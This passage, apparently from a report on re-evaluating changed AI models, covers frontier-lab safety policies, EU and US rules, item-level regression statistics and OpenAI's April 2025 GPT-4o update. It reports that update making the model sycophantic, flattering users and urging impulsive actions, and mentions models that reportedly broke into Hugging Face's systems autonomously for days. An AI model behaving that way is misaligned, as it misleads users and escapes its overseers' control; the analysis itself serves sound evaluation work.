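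The policy also covers internal deployment, on different terms. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company could pose risks "that significantly exceed" those of all models it has already analysed publicly. This applies to risks from automated research and from high-stakes misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions where the damage could be great. Because the 30 days start at the determination, the model could already have been in use for some time. The scope of the regular Risk Reports has also changed since version 3.0. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that version required the reports to cover internal models that posed significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. Anthropic now compares internal models with any model in a prior Risk Report, which can include earlier internal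 ones. The reports must still cover any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Anthropic has sometimes compared a new model with an earlier one because this is easier than deciding whether the new model has reached an absolute level of danger. By the time of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research. It therefore promised a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

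OpenAI's framework relies more on absolute levels. OpenAI measures capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement "during each covered deployment", and a model that reaches a level called High or Critical needs stronger safeguards. Because releases are frequent, the company relies on quick evaluations and periodically runs deeper studies to check that the quick ones still work. This is the screening arrangement from the bank's example, with the valuable addition that the deeper studies test the screen as well as the model.

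The framework also covers some internal use. A model at the High level in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, and a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to model misalignment inside the company, but objected that the framework generally does not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, which weakens the commitment.

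Whether a requirement applies can depend on its wording, as a dispute in February 2026 showed. GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model to reach High in cybersecurity, and safety experts claimed that the company had not put the required misalignment safeguards in place. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods, which it said the model had not shown.

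Both readings have some support in the document. The phrase about long-range autonomy appears in OpenAI's description of the risk, but the adjacent list of safeguards doesn't include that condition. A separate table on long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both that ability and a High capability, which is closer to OpenAI's reading. If informed readers can interpret a trigger in two ways, it gives little protection when the company has an interest in one of them. In July, the models that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reportedly worked independently for days, which Fortune notes would seem to meet the standard for autonomy.

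OpenAI has since moved towards checks at earlier stages. In August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work to strengthen safeguards across all stages of training, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the whole framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to external deployment. A stage trigger is hard to overlook, because employees cannot start using the model until the review is done. It gives less protection after external deployment, since updating a prompt or filter does not move the model to a new stage.

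The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Version 3, from September 2025, relies on judgement instead, and calls for a further assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. It also extends safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved from numerical triggers to words such as "material" and "significantly". Companies that use judgement can take account of changes that a numerical trigger would not capture, but outsiders find it much harder to check whether those companies have followed their own rules.

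### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable models. Companies can show that they meet these duties by signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, publicly summarizes how the company does so, and exists alongside the Preparedness Framework.

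Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a company that has signed the Code gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computation per answer, and a material change in how people use the model. A change can therefore require an update even if the model's weights stay the same, although the company initially decides what counts as material. If the company makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must generally also send an update at least every six months.

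Under the European Commission's guidelines, a customer who modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the customer cannot find out the original's training compute, and the original is one of the most capable models, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

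An ordinary customer's fine-tuning falls far below this limit. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for each token of text. If the bank fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, it uses about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a 500,000th of the limit. Fine-tuning on even benign data can weaken a model's safety behaviour, so the threshold is a very poor guide to whether anyone should test the result, though it is a reasonable way to decide who should carry a model developer's legal duties. Abraham and Bucknall add that the threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the surrounding system.

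The Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or sort job applications. These need a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements, before they go on the market and again after any "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Replacing the underlying model could easily count as one, unless the provider planned for it and can show that the system still complies. A deployer who makes a substantial modification takes over the provider's duties.

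Most of these obligations are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. Companies can therefore use different triggers, but the state can penalise a company that doesn't follow its own framework.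 The framework must also cover risks from internal use, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in early 2026 made it similar to California's law, so developers will probably have to decide in much the same way when a modification is substantial.

Public bodies that buy AI have less guidance. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an invented AI programme and a conventional software programme through the planning documents that the US Department of Defense uses for buying software. The core guidance covered modular development and general cybersecurity well, but gave weak or no direction on when to retrain a model and how to manage declining performance. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but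 Lugo and Davis conclude that programme offices still have to rely on inconsistent local interpretation. The study examined documents rather than real programmes, so some offices may do better than their instructions require.

### Relying on evidence from a similar model

Even when a trigger applies, a team may want to reuse old evidence. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together in its Risk Reports if it justifies each grouping. The EU's Code goes further and describes when a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Broadly, the company must have no reason to expect new kinds of risk, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant capability tests, and no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards should make it more dangerous. The company may then skip the independent external evaluation that the Code otherwise generally expects.

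There is a strong case for letting a provider rely on an earlier model's evaluation when it releases several versions a year that differ very little. Repeating months of specialist testing on a model that is only slightly cheaper to run would take testers away from models that need testing more. The risk is that people will infer too much from similar test results. Equal scores on capability tests are evidence that a new model can do no more harm than the old one with the same safeguards, but not that it will refuse the same requests, because refusal depends on training that those tests hardly measure.

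Small differences between versions can also add up. Version B may be close to A, C to B, and D to C, while D is far from A. Under the Code, the reference model should generally have had its own full assessment, which limits this problem. A deployer can adopt the same rule and let an old result cover a new version only if the version used for comparison went through the full test.

If the bank wants to reuse old results because two models are similar, it has to name the evidence it is reusing and the difference that might invalidate it. If a provider moves the same snapshot to new hardware at the same numerical precision, the old results probably still hold, provided a small sample of answers shows no shift. If the provider moves from 16-bit to 4-bit weights, accuracy results may still hold after a short check, but the bank should repeat the safety tests because compression can make a model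 less likely to refuse harmful requests. A new generation from the same developer shares a name and perhaps some training data with its predecessor, but that is not enough to justify reusing any results about the predecessor's behaviour.

### Approving changes in advance

Abraham and Bucknall note that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for re-evaluating changed products. The most fully developed scheme for AI is the predetermined change control plan of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Congress wrote into law in 2022. A manufacturer ordinarily has to apply to the FDA again before making a significant change to an authorised medical device. To use a plan, it describes certain future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

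The FDA's guidance asks for three parts. Take an invented program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays:

1. The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. Here the manufacturer wants to retrain the program so that it also works on images from two more makes of scanner. The list should be short and specific, and the changes must keep the device within its intended use.
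2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the program, test it and release the update. It includes acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The new version might have to find at least 92% of collapsed lungs on each make of scanner, including the old ones, on images that the developers did not use in training.
3. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes together. Retraining on new scanners could, for instance, make the program less accurate on old ones, and the assessment has to explain how the tests would reveal this.

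If the new version finds only 90% on one of the old scanners, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. If the manufacturer wants to add a third make of scanner not mentioned in the plan, it generally needs a new authorisation. Any departure from the plan therefore triggers a new evaluation, so nobody has to argue later about whether a change was "material". The manufacturer also has to choose its criteria before it has a finished product it wants to sell.

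Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn in use do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment.

This scheme is poorly suited to replacing a whole general-purpose model. The X-ray program has one task, one kind of input and an answer that doctors can verify, so its manufacturer can say in advance what retraining will alter and which errors it might introduce. When the bank's provider releases a new generation, the model's tone, refusals, tool use, knowledge and response to manipulation may all change at once, and the bank cannot list these changes beforehand. The bank also cannot describe the data or the training, which the provider controls and mostly keeps secret. An acceptance criterion also covers only the failures that somebody thought of when writing it. Allowing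 "replacement with the provider's next model" in a plan would mean approving a product that does not yet exist.

Companies in regulated fields already face product changes that a review procedure triggered only by code edits would miss. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, draws on experience with an assistant built into a clinical research platform. A new model version from the provider, an edited prompt template or an updated document collection can each alter such a product without any visible change to the host application's code. Zhou argues that if behaviour shifts significantly, the company may have to reassess the product or even notify its regulator.

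Parts of the FDA's scheme are still useful to the bank. The bank can write a plan for narrow changes that it controls, such as adding documents to the assistant's library or rewording instructions about tone, with fixed tests for each. For a new model, it can at least set its acceptance criteria before anyone sees the candidate's scores. Before release, the candidate would have to meet those criteria, and the bank would also have to search for faults they do not cover.

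### Three changes at the bank

The bank is considering a new system prompt, a fine-tune of its current model on past complaints, and the provider's next-generation model. Applying the triggers leads to quite different conclusions about whether each change requires new evaluation.

| Trigger | New system prompt | Fine-tune | New generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Never applies | Almost never applies | Usually applies to the developer, not to the bank |
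| Measured capability | Rarely applies | May apply | Usually applies |
| Measured behaviour | Depends on the edit | Usually applies | Almost always applies |
| Changed component | Applies | Applies if weights are on the list | Applies |
| Elapsed time | Applies only when a test is due | Applies only when a test is due | Applies only when a test is due |

Only the component trigger is certain to apply to the prompt edit. The bank should run its screening test on the whole range of complaints, not just the behaviour the edit is meant to change, because even a style instruction, like Anthropic's limit on answer length, can have wider effects. If the edit concerns refusals or the handling of account details, the bank should go straight to the full safety tests, because missing a problem there would be far worse than the expense of testing.

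Formal rules handle the fine-tune worst. The bank's training run is far below the Commission's threshold, and answering complaints is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the rule on substantial modification probably does not apply either. Abraham and Bucknall's list of components omits the weights, so under their scheme a full re-evaluation would depend on what the fixed tests detect. The bank should add weights to its own list and run every safety test after any fine-tune, however harmless the data look. If it later trained the assistant to help decide who gets a loan, the intended purpose would change, and the high-risk rules could apply once they are in force.

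Nearly every trigger applies to a new generation of model, so the bank needs to run the full evaluation. The provider has probably tested whether the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, and the bank can reasonably rely on those tests because it has no means of repeating them. But the bank has to test for itself whether its assistant, with its particular prompt and filters, gives one customer's account details to another.

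## Comparing the old and new models item by item

The bank runs its full evaluation, and the incumbent gets 1,800 of the 2,000 test items right while the candidate gets 1,840. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, and a manager who sees only these totals will probably approve the switch. But very different candidates could have the same total. One might get the same 1,800 items right and 40 more, while another might get 160 of those items wrong and all 200 that the incumbent missed right. To tell which it has, the bank must compare the two models' answers to each item.

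### Negative flips and their rate

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 1,700 | 100 |
| Incumbent wrong | 140 | 60 |

A negative flip is a test item that the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong, and a positive flip is the opposite. The bank has 100 negative flips and 140 positive ones, for a net gain of 40.

A new mistake can easily do more harm than fixing an old one does good. If the old model has always handled joint accounts badly, staff already check those replies, and a better model mainly saves them work. But nobody checks the replies the old model reliably gets right, so new mistakes there go straight to customers.

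Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways:

Share of all items = 100 / 2,000 = 5.0%

Share of items the incumbent got right = 100 / 1,800 = 5.6%

The first figure is the share of the whole suite that got worse. The second estimates the chance that the candidate will fail on something the incumbent handles today. They are close here because the incumbent is usually right, but they differ more when the incumbent is weaker. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses the second. When Qwen 3 replaced Qwen 2.5 on 3,000 exam questions, 365 answers went from right to wrong, which is 12% of all the questions but 29% of the 1,245 that the old model had answered correctly. Reports of a flip rate should therefore include its denominator.

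Their study covers six updates to openly released models, nearly all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Five of its results show how loosely losses follow the average:

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (25%) |
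| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Competition maths (MATH) | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | School maths (GSM8K) | +4.8 | 85 of 1,047 (8%) |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | School maths (GSM8K) | +9.2 | 45 of 1,075 (4%) |

Luck probably explains part of the exam results. The models had to pick an option without reasoning first, so some of the old model's correct answers were lucky guesses that the new model would not necessarily repeat.

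### Testing whether the totals differ

The bank also needs to know whether chance alone could explain the 40 extra correct replies. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the items on which one model is right and the other wrong. Call the number of negative flips b and the number of positive flips c. If the models are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, and b and c should be roughly equal. The test statistic is:

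(b − c)² / (b + c) = (100 − 140)² / 240 = 6.67

If the two models were equally accurate, a value this large would occur only about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01), so the candidate is probably more accurate on items of this kind. A common mistake is to treat the two scores as independent, as if the models had answered different questions. For the bank, this would raise p to about 0.03, but the effect is often larger. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, calculate that for a typical compressed model the mistake roughly doubles the apparent margin of error, so people can dismiss real damage as noise.

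Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided version of the test, which checks only for deterioration. It gives the probability that at least b of the b + c flips would be negative if every flip were a fair coin toss. The test shows no sign of deterioration across the bank's whole suite. But suppose the suite has five categories, and the 400 items on account details show 13 negative flips and 2 positive ones. Fair coin tosses would give 13 or more negatives out of 15 only 0.4% of the time. Testing five categories at the usual 5% level carries a 23% risk of at least one false alarm, so the bank should use a stricter level of 1% for each. The account-details result is significant even at that level, so the candidate is probably worse at protecting account details even though it is better overall.

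McNemar's test gives every mistake the same weight, so 100 trivial gains would cancel out 100 dangerous losses and give a statistic of zero. It also cannot identify which flips are lasting changes.

A non-significant result is only weak evidence that the candidate is no worse, especially in a small category. If 12% of the items in a 200-item category flip and the candidate is truly 3 points worse, the one-sided test will detect the drop only about a third of the time. The bank should therefore report the likely range of the difference as well as its significance, and put more items in the categories where mistakes are serious.

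### Why one run per item misleads

So far each model has answered each item once, but single answers can be unstable even when nothing has changed. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark items at temperature zero, then ran exactly the same command again, and the marks on 1.3% of the items changed. Moving the model to other hardware or serving software, which in theory should make no difference, changed the marks on up to 2.8%. Accuracy did not fall significantly in any of these reruns.

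The share of changed marks is a poor guide to damage by itself. Two compressed versions of the same model had almost identical shares, 8.7% and 9.0%. The first was as accurate as the original because its gains and losses balanced out. The second lost more marks than it gained, and its accuracy fell by 0.8 points, far more than chance would explain.

Random sampling, which many chatbots use, makes the problem larger. If both models answer an item correctly 80% of the time, a single run of each has a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of producing an apparent negative flip. 600 such items in the bank would produce about 96 negative flips and 96 positive ones without any real change. Single runs can also hide real losses. An item that falls from ten correct answers in ten to six in ten will still look unchanged in 60% of single-run comparisons, although customers will now often get a wrong reply.

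Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the uncertainty in a comparison into two parts. If A and B are the two models' marks on an item:

Variance of (A − B) = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from the suite containing these items rather than other, equally suitable ones, and prediction variance comes from a model giving different answers to the same item. Across many benchmarks, Wang finds that prediction variance is usually larger than data variance when researchers compare models on the same items. The bank can reduce prediction variance by running each item K times and averaging the results, which divides it by K.

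In the bank's example the variance per item is about 0.12. Suppose that 0.09 of this comes from varying answers and 0.03 from the choice of items. With one run, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.12 / 2,000), or 0.77 percentage points. Averaging ten runs reduces the variance to 0.03 + 0.009 = 0.039, and the standard error to 0.44 points. Wang gives a real example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If a researcher treats the scores of two typical models as independent, the scores must differ by about 11 points to count as significantly different. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

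Repeats cannot remove the data variance, so they cannot make up for a small or unrepresentative suite. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, and the balance could differ for tone or refusals.

### The Reliable Change Index

With repeated runs, the bank can also look for change in individual items. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrows a method from clinical psychology, where researchers use the Reliable Change Index (RCI) to decide whether a patient's score has moved by more than measurement error. Here the test item takes the place of the patient, and p is the share of ten runs in which a model gets the item right:

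RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S_diff

S_diff = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²)

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

SEM is the standard error of measurement for one model. SD is the spread of p across all items, and r is the reliability, which is high if the two halves of the runs give similar item scores. An RCI above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. In Cacioli's comparison of Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, S_diff was 0.085. An item that fell from nine correct answers to six would have an RCI of −0.3 / 0.085, or about −3.5, and would count as reliably worse.

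Cacioli took 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics, and collected ten answers to each from four models:

| Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +1.6 | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.8 | 15.3% | 12.7% |

These percentages refer to the full set of 2,000 questions. Both updates produced a small net gain, made up of much larger gains and losses. The losses also clustered by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics while improving in the other three subjects, and Qwen 3 got worse at law.

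For the Llama update, Cacioli also compared the index with single runs at temperature zero. The single runs missed 42% of the items that the index classed as reliably changed. Of the items that the single runs marked as changed, the index classed 25% as showing no reliable change. (The paper's abstract calls this 25% a share of unchanged items, which is a different quantity.)

The experiment covers only two updates, one benchmark and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some of the change in item scores is regression toward the middle. If the old model scored ten out of ten on an item, partly by luck, the new model cannot score higher, and if it scored zero, the new model cannot score lower. Cacioli points out that this regression cannot explain why different subjects declined in the two model families.

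The paper's counts for Llama are also inconsistent. The full set contains 426 reliably changed items, but a later passage gives 591 for what should be a subset of it. This affects a check in which Cacioli shuffled the version labels to see how many changes in each direction could arise by chance. The later passage's counts for Llama exceed the upper limit of 229, but the full-set counts, about 220 gains and 206 losses, do not. For Qwen the counts agree, and the 306 gains just exceeded the limit of 299 while the 254 losses fell within it. The shuffle seems to swap all of an item's old answers with all its new ones, which would reverse the direction of the change but not alter its size. If so, the check shows only that losses were not unusually numerous compared with gains, and many of the losses could still be real.

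The method also applies one value of S_diff to every item. Items that a model always or never gets right hardly vary between runs, and they lower S_diff so much that a shift of two answers in ten counts as reliable. But if both models get an item right half the time, chance alone produces a shift of at least two answers in about 50% of comparisons. Cacioli reports that separate error estimates for easy and hard items flagged even more changes, which is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. The index therefore probably counts too many items as changed, which would make the 42% too high. However, about 71% of Llama's 426 changed items and 84% of Qwen's 560 moved by at least four answers in ten, so the movement in both directions seems real even if its exact extent is uncertain.

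More simply, the bank can run each model ten times and treat an item as changed only if the number of correct answers changes by at least five. For an item that both models answer correctly half the time, chance produces a shift that large about 4% of the time, and less often for easier or harder items. Cacioli recommends at least three runs, which improves the totals with little extra work. For a single item, however, three runs give comparable evidence only if the answers go from all right to all wrong, or the reverse.

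### Predicting and reducing flips

Unlike test items, customers' requests don't come with known answers. If the bank could predict which requests the candidate would get wrong and the incumbent right, it could send them to staff or back to the incumbent. Sheng and Lu tried several signals for predicting this on exam questions, maths and programming. One was the new model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its own answer. Others measured how far the two versions disagreed, such as how much lower a probability the old model assigned to the new model's answer.

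No signal was best in every case. Confidence worked best on exam questions, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. But that range covers only questions the old model had answered correctly, and in live use nobody knows which those are. Across all questions the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, presumably because confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong. Measures of disagreement helped more often on code and harder maths, though not for every update. The old model's confidence predicted flips fairly well on exam questions but little better than chance on HumanEval, so the bank can't safely limit its retesting to items on which the old model had low confidence.

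Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In three trials, the better signal caught between 29% and 40% of the negative flips. But the old model answers some of these requests worse than the new one, and only one trial produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three problems. Sheng and Lu had also chosen the signal after seeing the results. The method requires both models to stay in service, so it is of little use to a customer whose provider is about to shut the old one down. The disagreement signals also require access to the models' internal probabilities or states.

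Developers can try to prevent flips during training instead. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) applied the negative flip rate, a measure from image recognition, to BERT, an early language model that sorts text into classes. Moving to a larger version raised accuracy on one task by 0.35 points but caused negative flips on 2.8% of all items, about eight times the gain. Even retraining the same model with a different random seed caused negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of items, depending on the task.

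The paper tested two remedies for negative flips, which are items the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In distillation, the developer trains the new model partly to match the old one's outputs, here on the examples with negative flips. In an ensemble, several new models vote on each answer. In the move to the larger model, distillation cut negative flips by 36% on average and the ensemble cut them by 21%. The ensemble did better when the old and new models had the same design.

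Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, extended the work to models that generate text. They fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2 for the same test of everyday language understanding. The models' accuracies were 72.7% and 72.9%, but 10.3% of all items were negative flips. To reduce these, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to match the new model wherever it already predicted the next token correctly and the old model everywhere else. This cut negative flips by about 40% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. It helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one, and in one case it slightly increased the flips.

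Echterhoff and colleagues also count items on which both models are wrong in different ways, because users learn to cope with a familiar mistake. This seems right for the bank's reviewers, who would miss a new kind of error even if accuracy stayed the same. A new model trained to imitate the old one may also pick up its biases. The bank rents its model and cannot train it this way, so it has to detect flips and decide which ones it can accept.

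### Setting up the comparison

The bank should freeze the suite before anyone runs the candidate on it, because staff who add or delete items after seeing the candidate's answers can shift the result without meaning to. The suite also needs plenty of ordinary requests that the incumbent handles well. Teams often write tests in response to the incumbent's past mistakes, but an item that the incumbent fails can never be a negative flip.

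Evaluators should rerun the old model on the test suite alongside the new one, with the same settings and scoring. Comparing the old model's two runs shows how often answers change from right to wrong even when the model stays the same. If the old model has 70 of these negative flips between its two runs, 100 for the new model are less alarming.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping items whose marks never change when the model answers them ten times with some randomness. On MMLU-Pro, this removed nearly half the items and kept 86% to 89% of the flips that compression caused. The shortcut suits small changes to the same model. It would be risky with a new generation, because the dropped items include all those the incumbent always gets right, and getting those wrong would be especially damaging.

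Next, the bank has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters. Suppose five of the 100 negative flips reveal another customer's details, and the bank counts each of these as 100 ordinary mistakes. The losses then total 595, while the gains total 140 if they are all ordinary, so the candidate that looked better now looks much worse. The choice of 100 is arbitrary, and enough improvements in tone can still outweigh a disclosure in a weighted total, so a separate limit is safer for the most serious failures.

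Zhou recommends separate test sets for different risks, including factual errors, out-of-scope advice, privacy, bias and deliberate misuse. The bank might adopt these categories and limits:

| Category | Items | Runs per item | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details and identity | 400 | 10 | No disclosure in any run |
| Advice the bank may not give | 200 | 10 | Such advice in under 1% of runs |
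| Fees, rules and deadlines | 800 | 5 | At most 1 point below the incumbent |
| Format and tool calls | 300 | 5 | At least 99.5% valid |
| Tone and clarity | 300 | 3 | At most 3 points below the incumbent |

The bank should write these limits down before it sees any results, because people who want the new model will find reasons to accept whatever it scores. If a candidate fails, the bank should also require the team to change something and explain the change before testing again. Otherwise, a candidate that should fail but has a 20% chance of passing each test by luck has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

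Even if 300 independent format tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or 200 conversations a day at the bank's volume. Repeated runs help most with intermittent faults. If a fault appears one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it, while ten runs have a 35% chance. No limit covers behaviours that the suite doesn't test.

Under this plan each model gives 12,400 answers, far too many for people to mark. An automatic grader can mark most of them, provided that someone checks whether it treats both models' answers alike. The bank can also work in two stages, running every item three times and then collecting ten new answers from each model for the items whose scores changed. It should judge those items only on the new answers, because chance variation in the first answers helped determine which items were selected. The first stage can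 still miss smaller losses, so the most serious categories should have all ten runs from the start.

Format and tool use need their own category because a sensible reply is useless if the bank's software cannot read it. In a small manual trial, Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to several versions of Claude, three to five times each. Database and login functions mostly stayed stable, while tasks that required structured output changed more. One version wrapped its output in an extra layer of metadata, and another wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Many such answers might look fine to a human reader and still break the program that receives them. The trial is too small to give reliable rates, and Chishti and colleagues call their pass limits intuitive.

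For tool use, the bank should check whether the candidate calls the right tool with valid details, and whether it avoids calling a tool when it shouldn't. An assistant fails if it writes a polite, accurate reply but never records the complaint.

### Re-tuning the prompt

The bank has spent a year adjusting its system prompt to the incumbent. Some of the prompt's instructions correct faults that the candidate may not have, and the candidate may follow others too literally. Comparing both models on this prompt could therefore be unfair to the candidate. But if the bank writes a new prompt for the candidate, it cannot tell whether the model or the prompt caused a gain or a flip.

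Running both models with both prompts largely separates the effect of the new model from the effect of the new prompt. Suppose the incumbent scores 90% with the old prompt, and the candidate scores 92% with the old prompt and 94% with the new one. If the incumbent also reaches 92% with the new prompt, about half of the four-point improvement comes from the prompt, which the bank could have adopted without changing models. The release decision still depends on comparing the current system with the exact combination of model and prompt that would replace it. The other two combinations help the bank explain the result.

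The team should tune the prompt on a separate set of items and keep the frozen suite for the final comparison. If it tunes on the frozen suite, it will partly select for prompts that scored well by chance. One run at 90% accuracy on 2,000 items typically has a standard error of 0.67 points. If 20 equally good prompts each have an independent error of that size, the highest scorer will appear about 1.25 points better than it is, which is more than half of the candidate's original lead.

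Chishti and colleagues list prompt changes, followed by new validation, among the remedies for a failed limit. That validation should cover the whole suite, not only the category that failed, because an instruction that improves one kind of reply can make another worse, as Anthropic found with its limit on answer length. If the candidate still fails after a few rounds of tuning, it may be better for the bank to test another model than to keep adding instructions to a prompt that each later replacement will inherit.

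## Finding changes that no existing test looks for

The item-by-item comparison covers only behaviours that the bank's suite tests. A candidate could meet every limit and still side with every angry customer, or hint at refunds that the bank won't pay. Finding such changes takes an open-ended search.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail a change that none of the company's checks stopped. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. After the update, GPT-4o flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

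OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the update put too much weight on short-term feedback.

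Two changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main training signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. Training favours the answer with the higher total. One change adds user approval to the total with a weight of 0.3. A second change, which favours agreeable answers, adds the same number of points to each answer as the first. With either change alone, the honest answer still wins by 9.5 to 8.7, so testing them separately would show nothing wrong. The flattering answer wins by 11.4 to 11 when both changes are made.

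OpenAI tested the combined model before launching it. The offline tests, which run on stored prompts, generally looked good. The safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and launched the model.

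The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, after two days of watching early use, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was ill-suited to catching this fault because training had taught the model to win users' approval, and the test partly measured whether users approved. A test written for sycophancy would have had the best chance. OpenAI could have foreseen the need for one, since staff had discussed the risk for some time, researchers were studying related problems, and the company's published rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The bank can look for similar gaps with little effort by listing every rule in its conduct policy and system prompt and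 marking those that no test covers.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch, if necessary on qualitative evidence alone and even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try updates early in some cases. It said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It had said little about this one because it expected the change to be minor.

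### How much an expert's doubt should count

The testers turned out to be right, which makes their doubt look like stronger evidence than it was. The value of their warning depends on how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well, which OpenAI doesn't report in its account.

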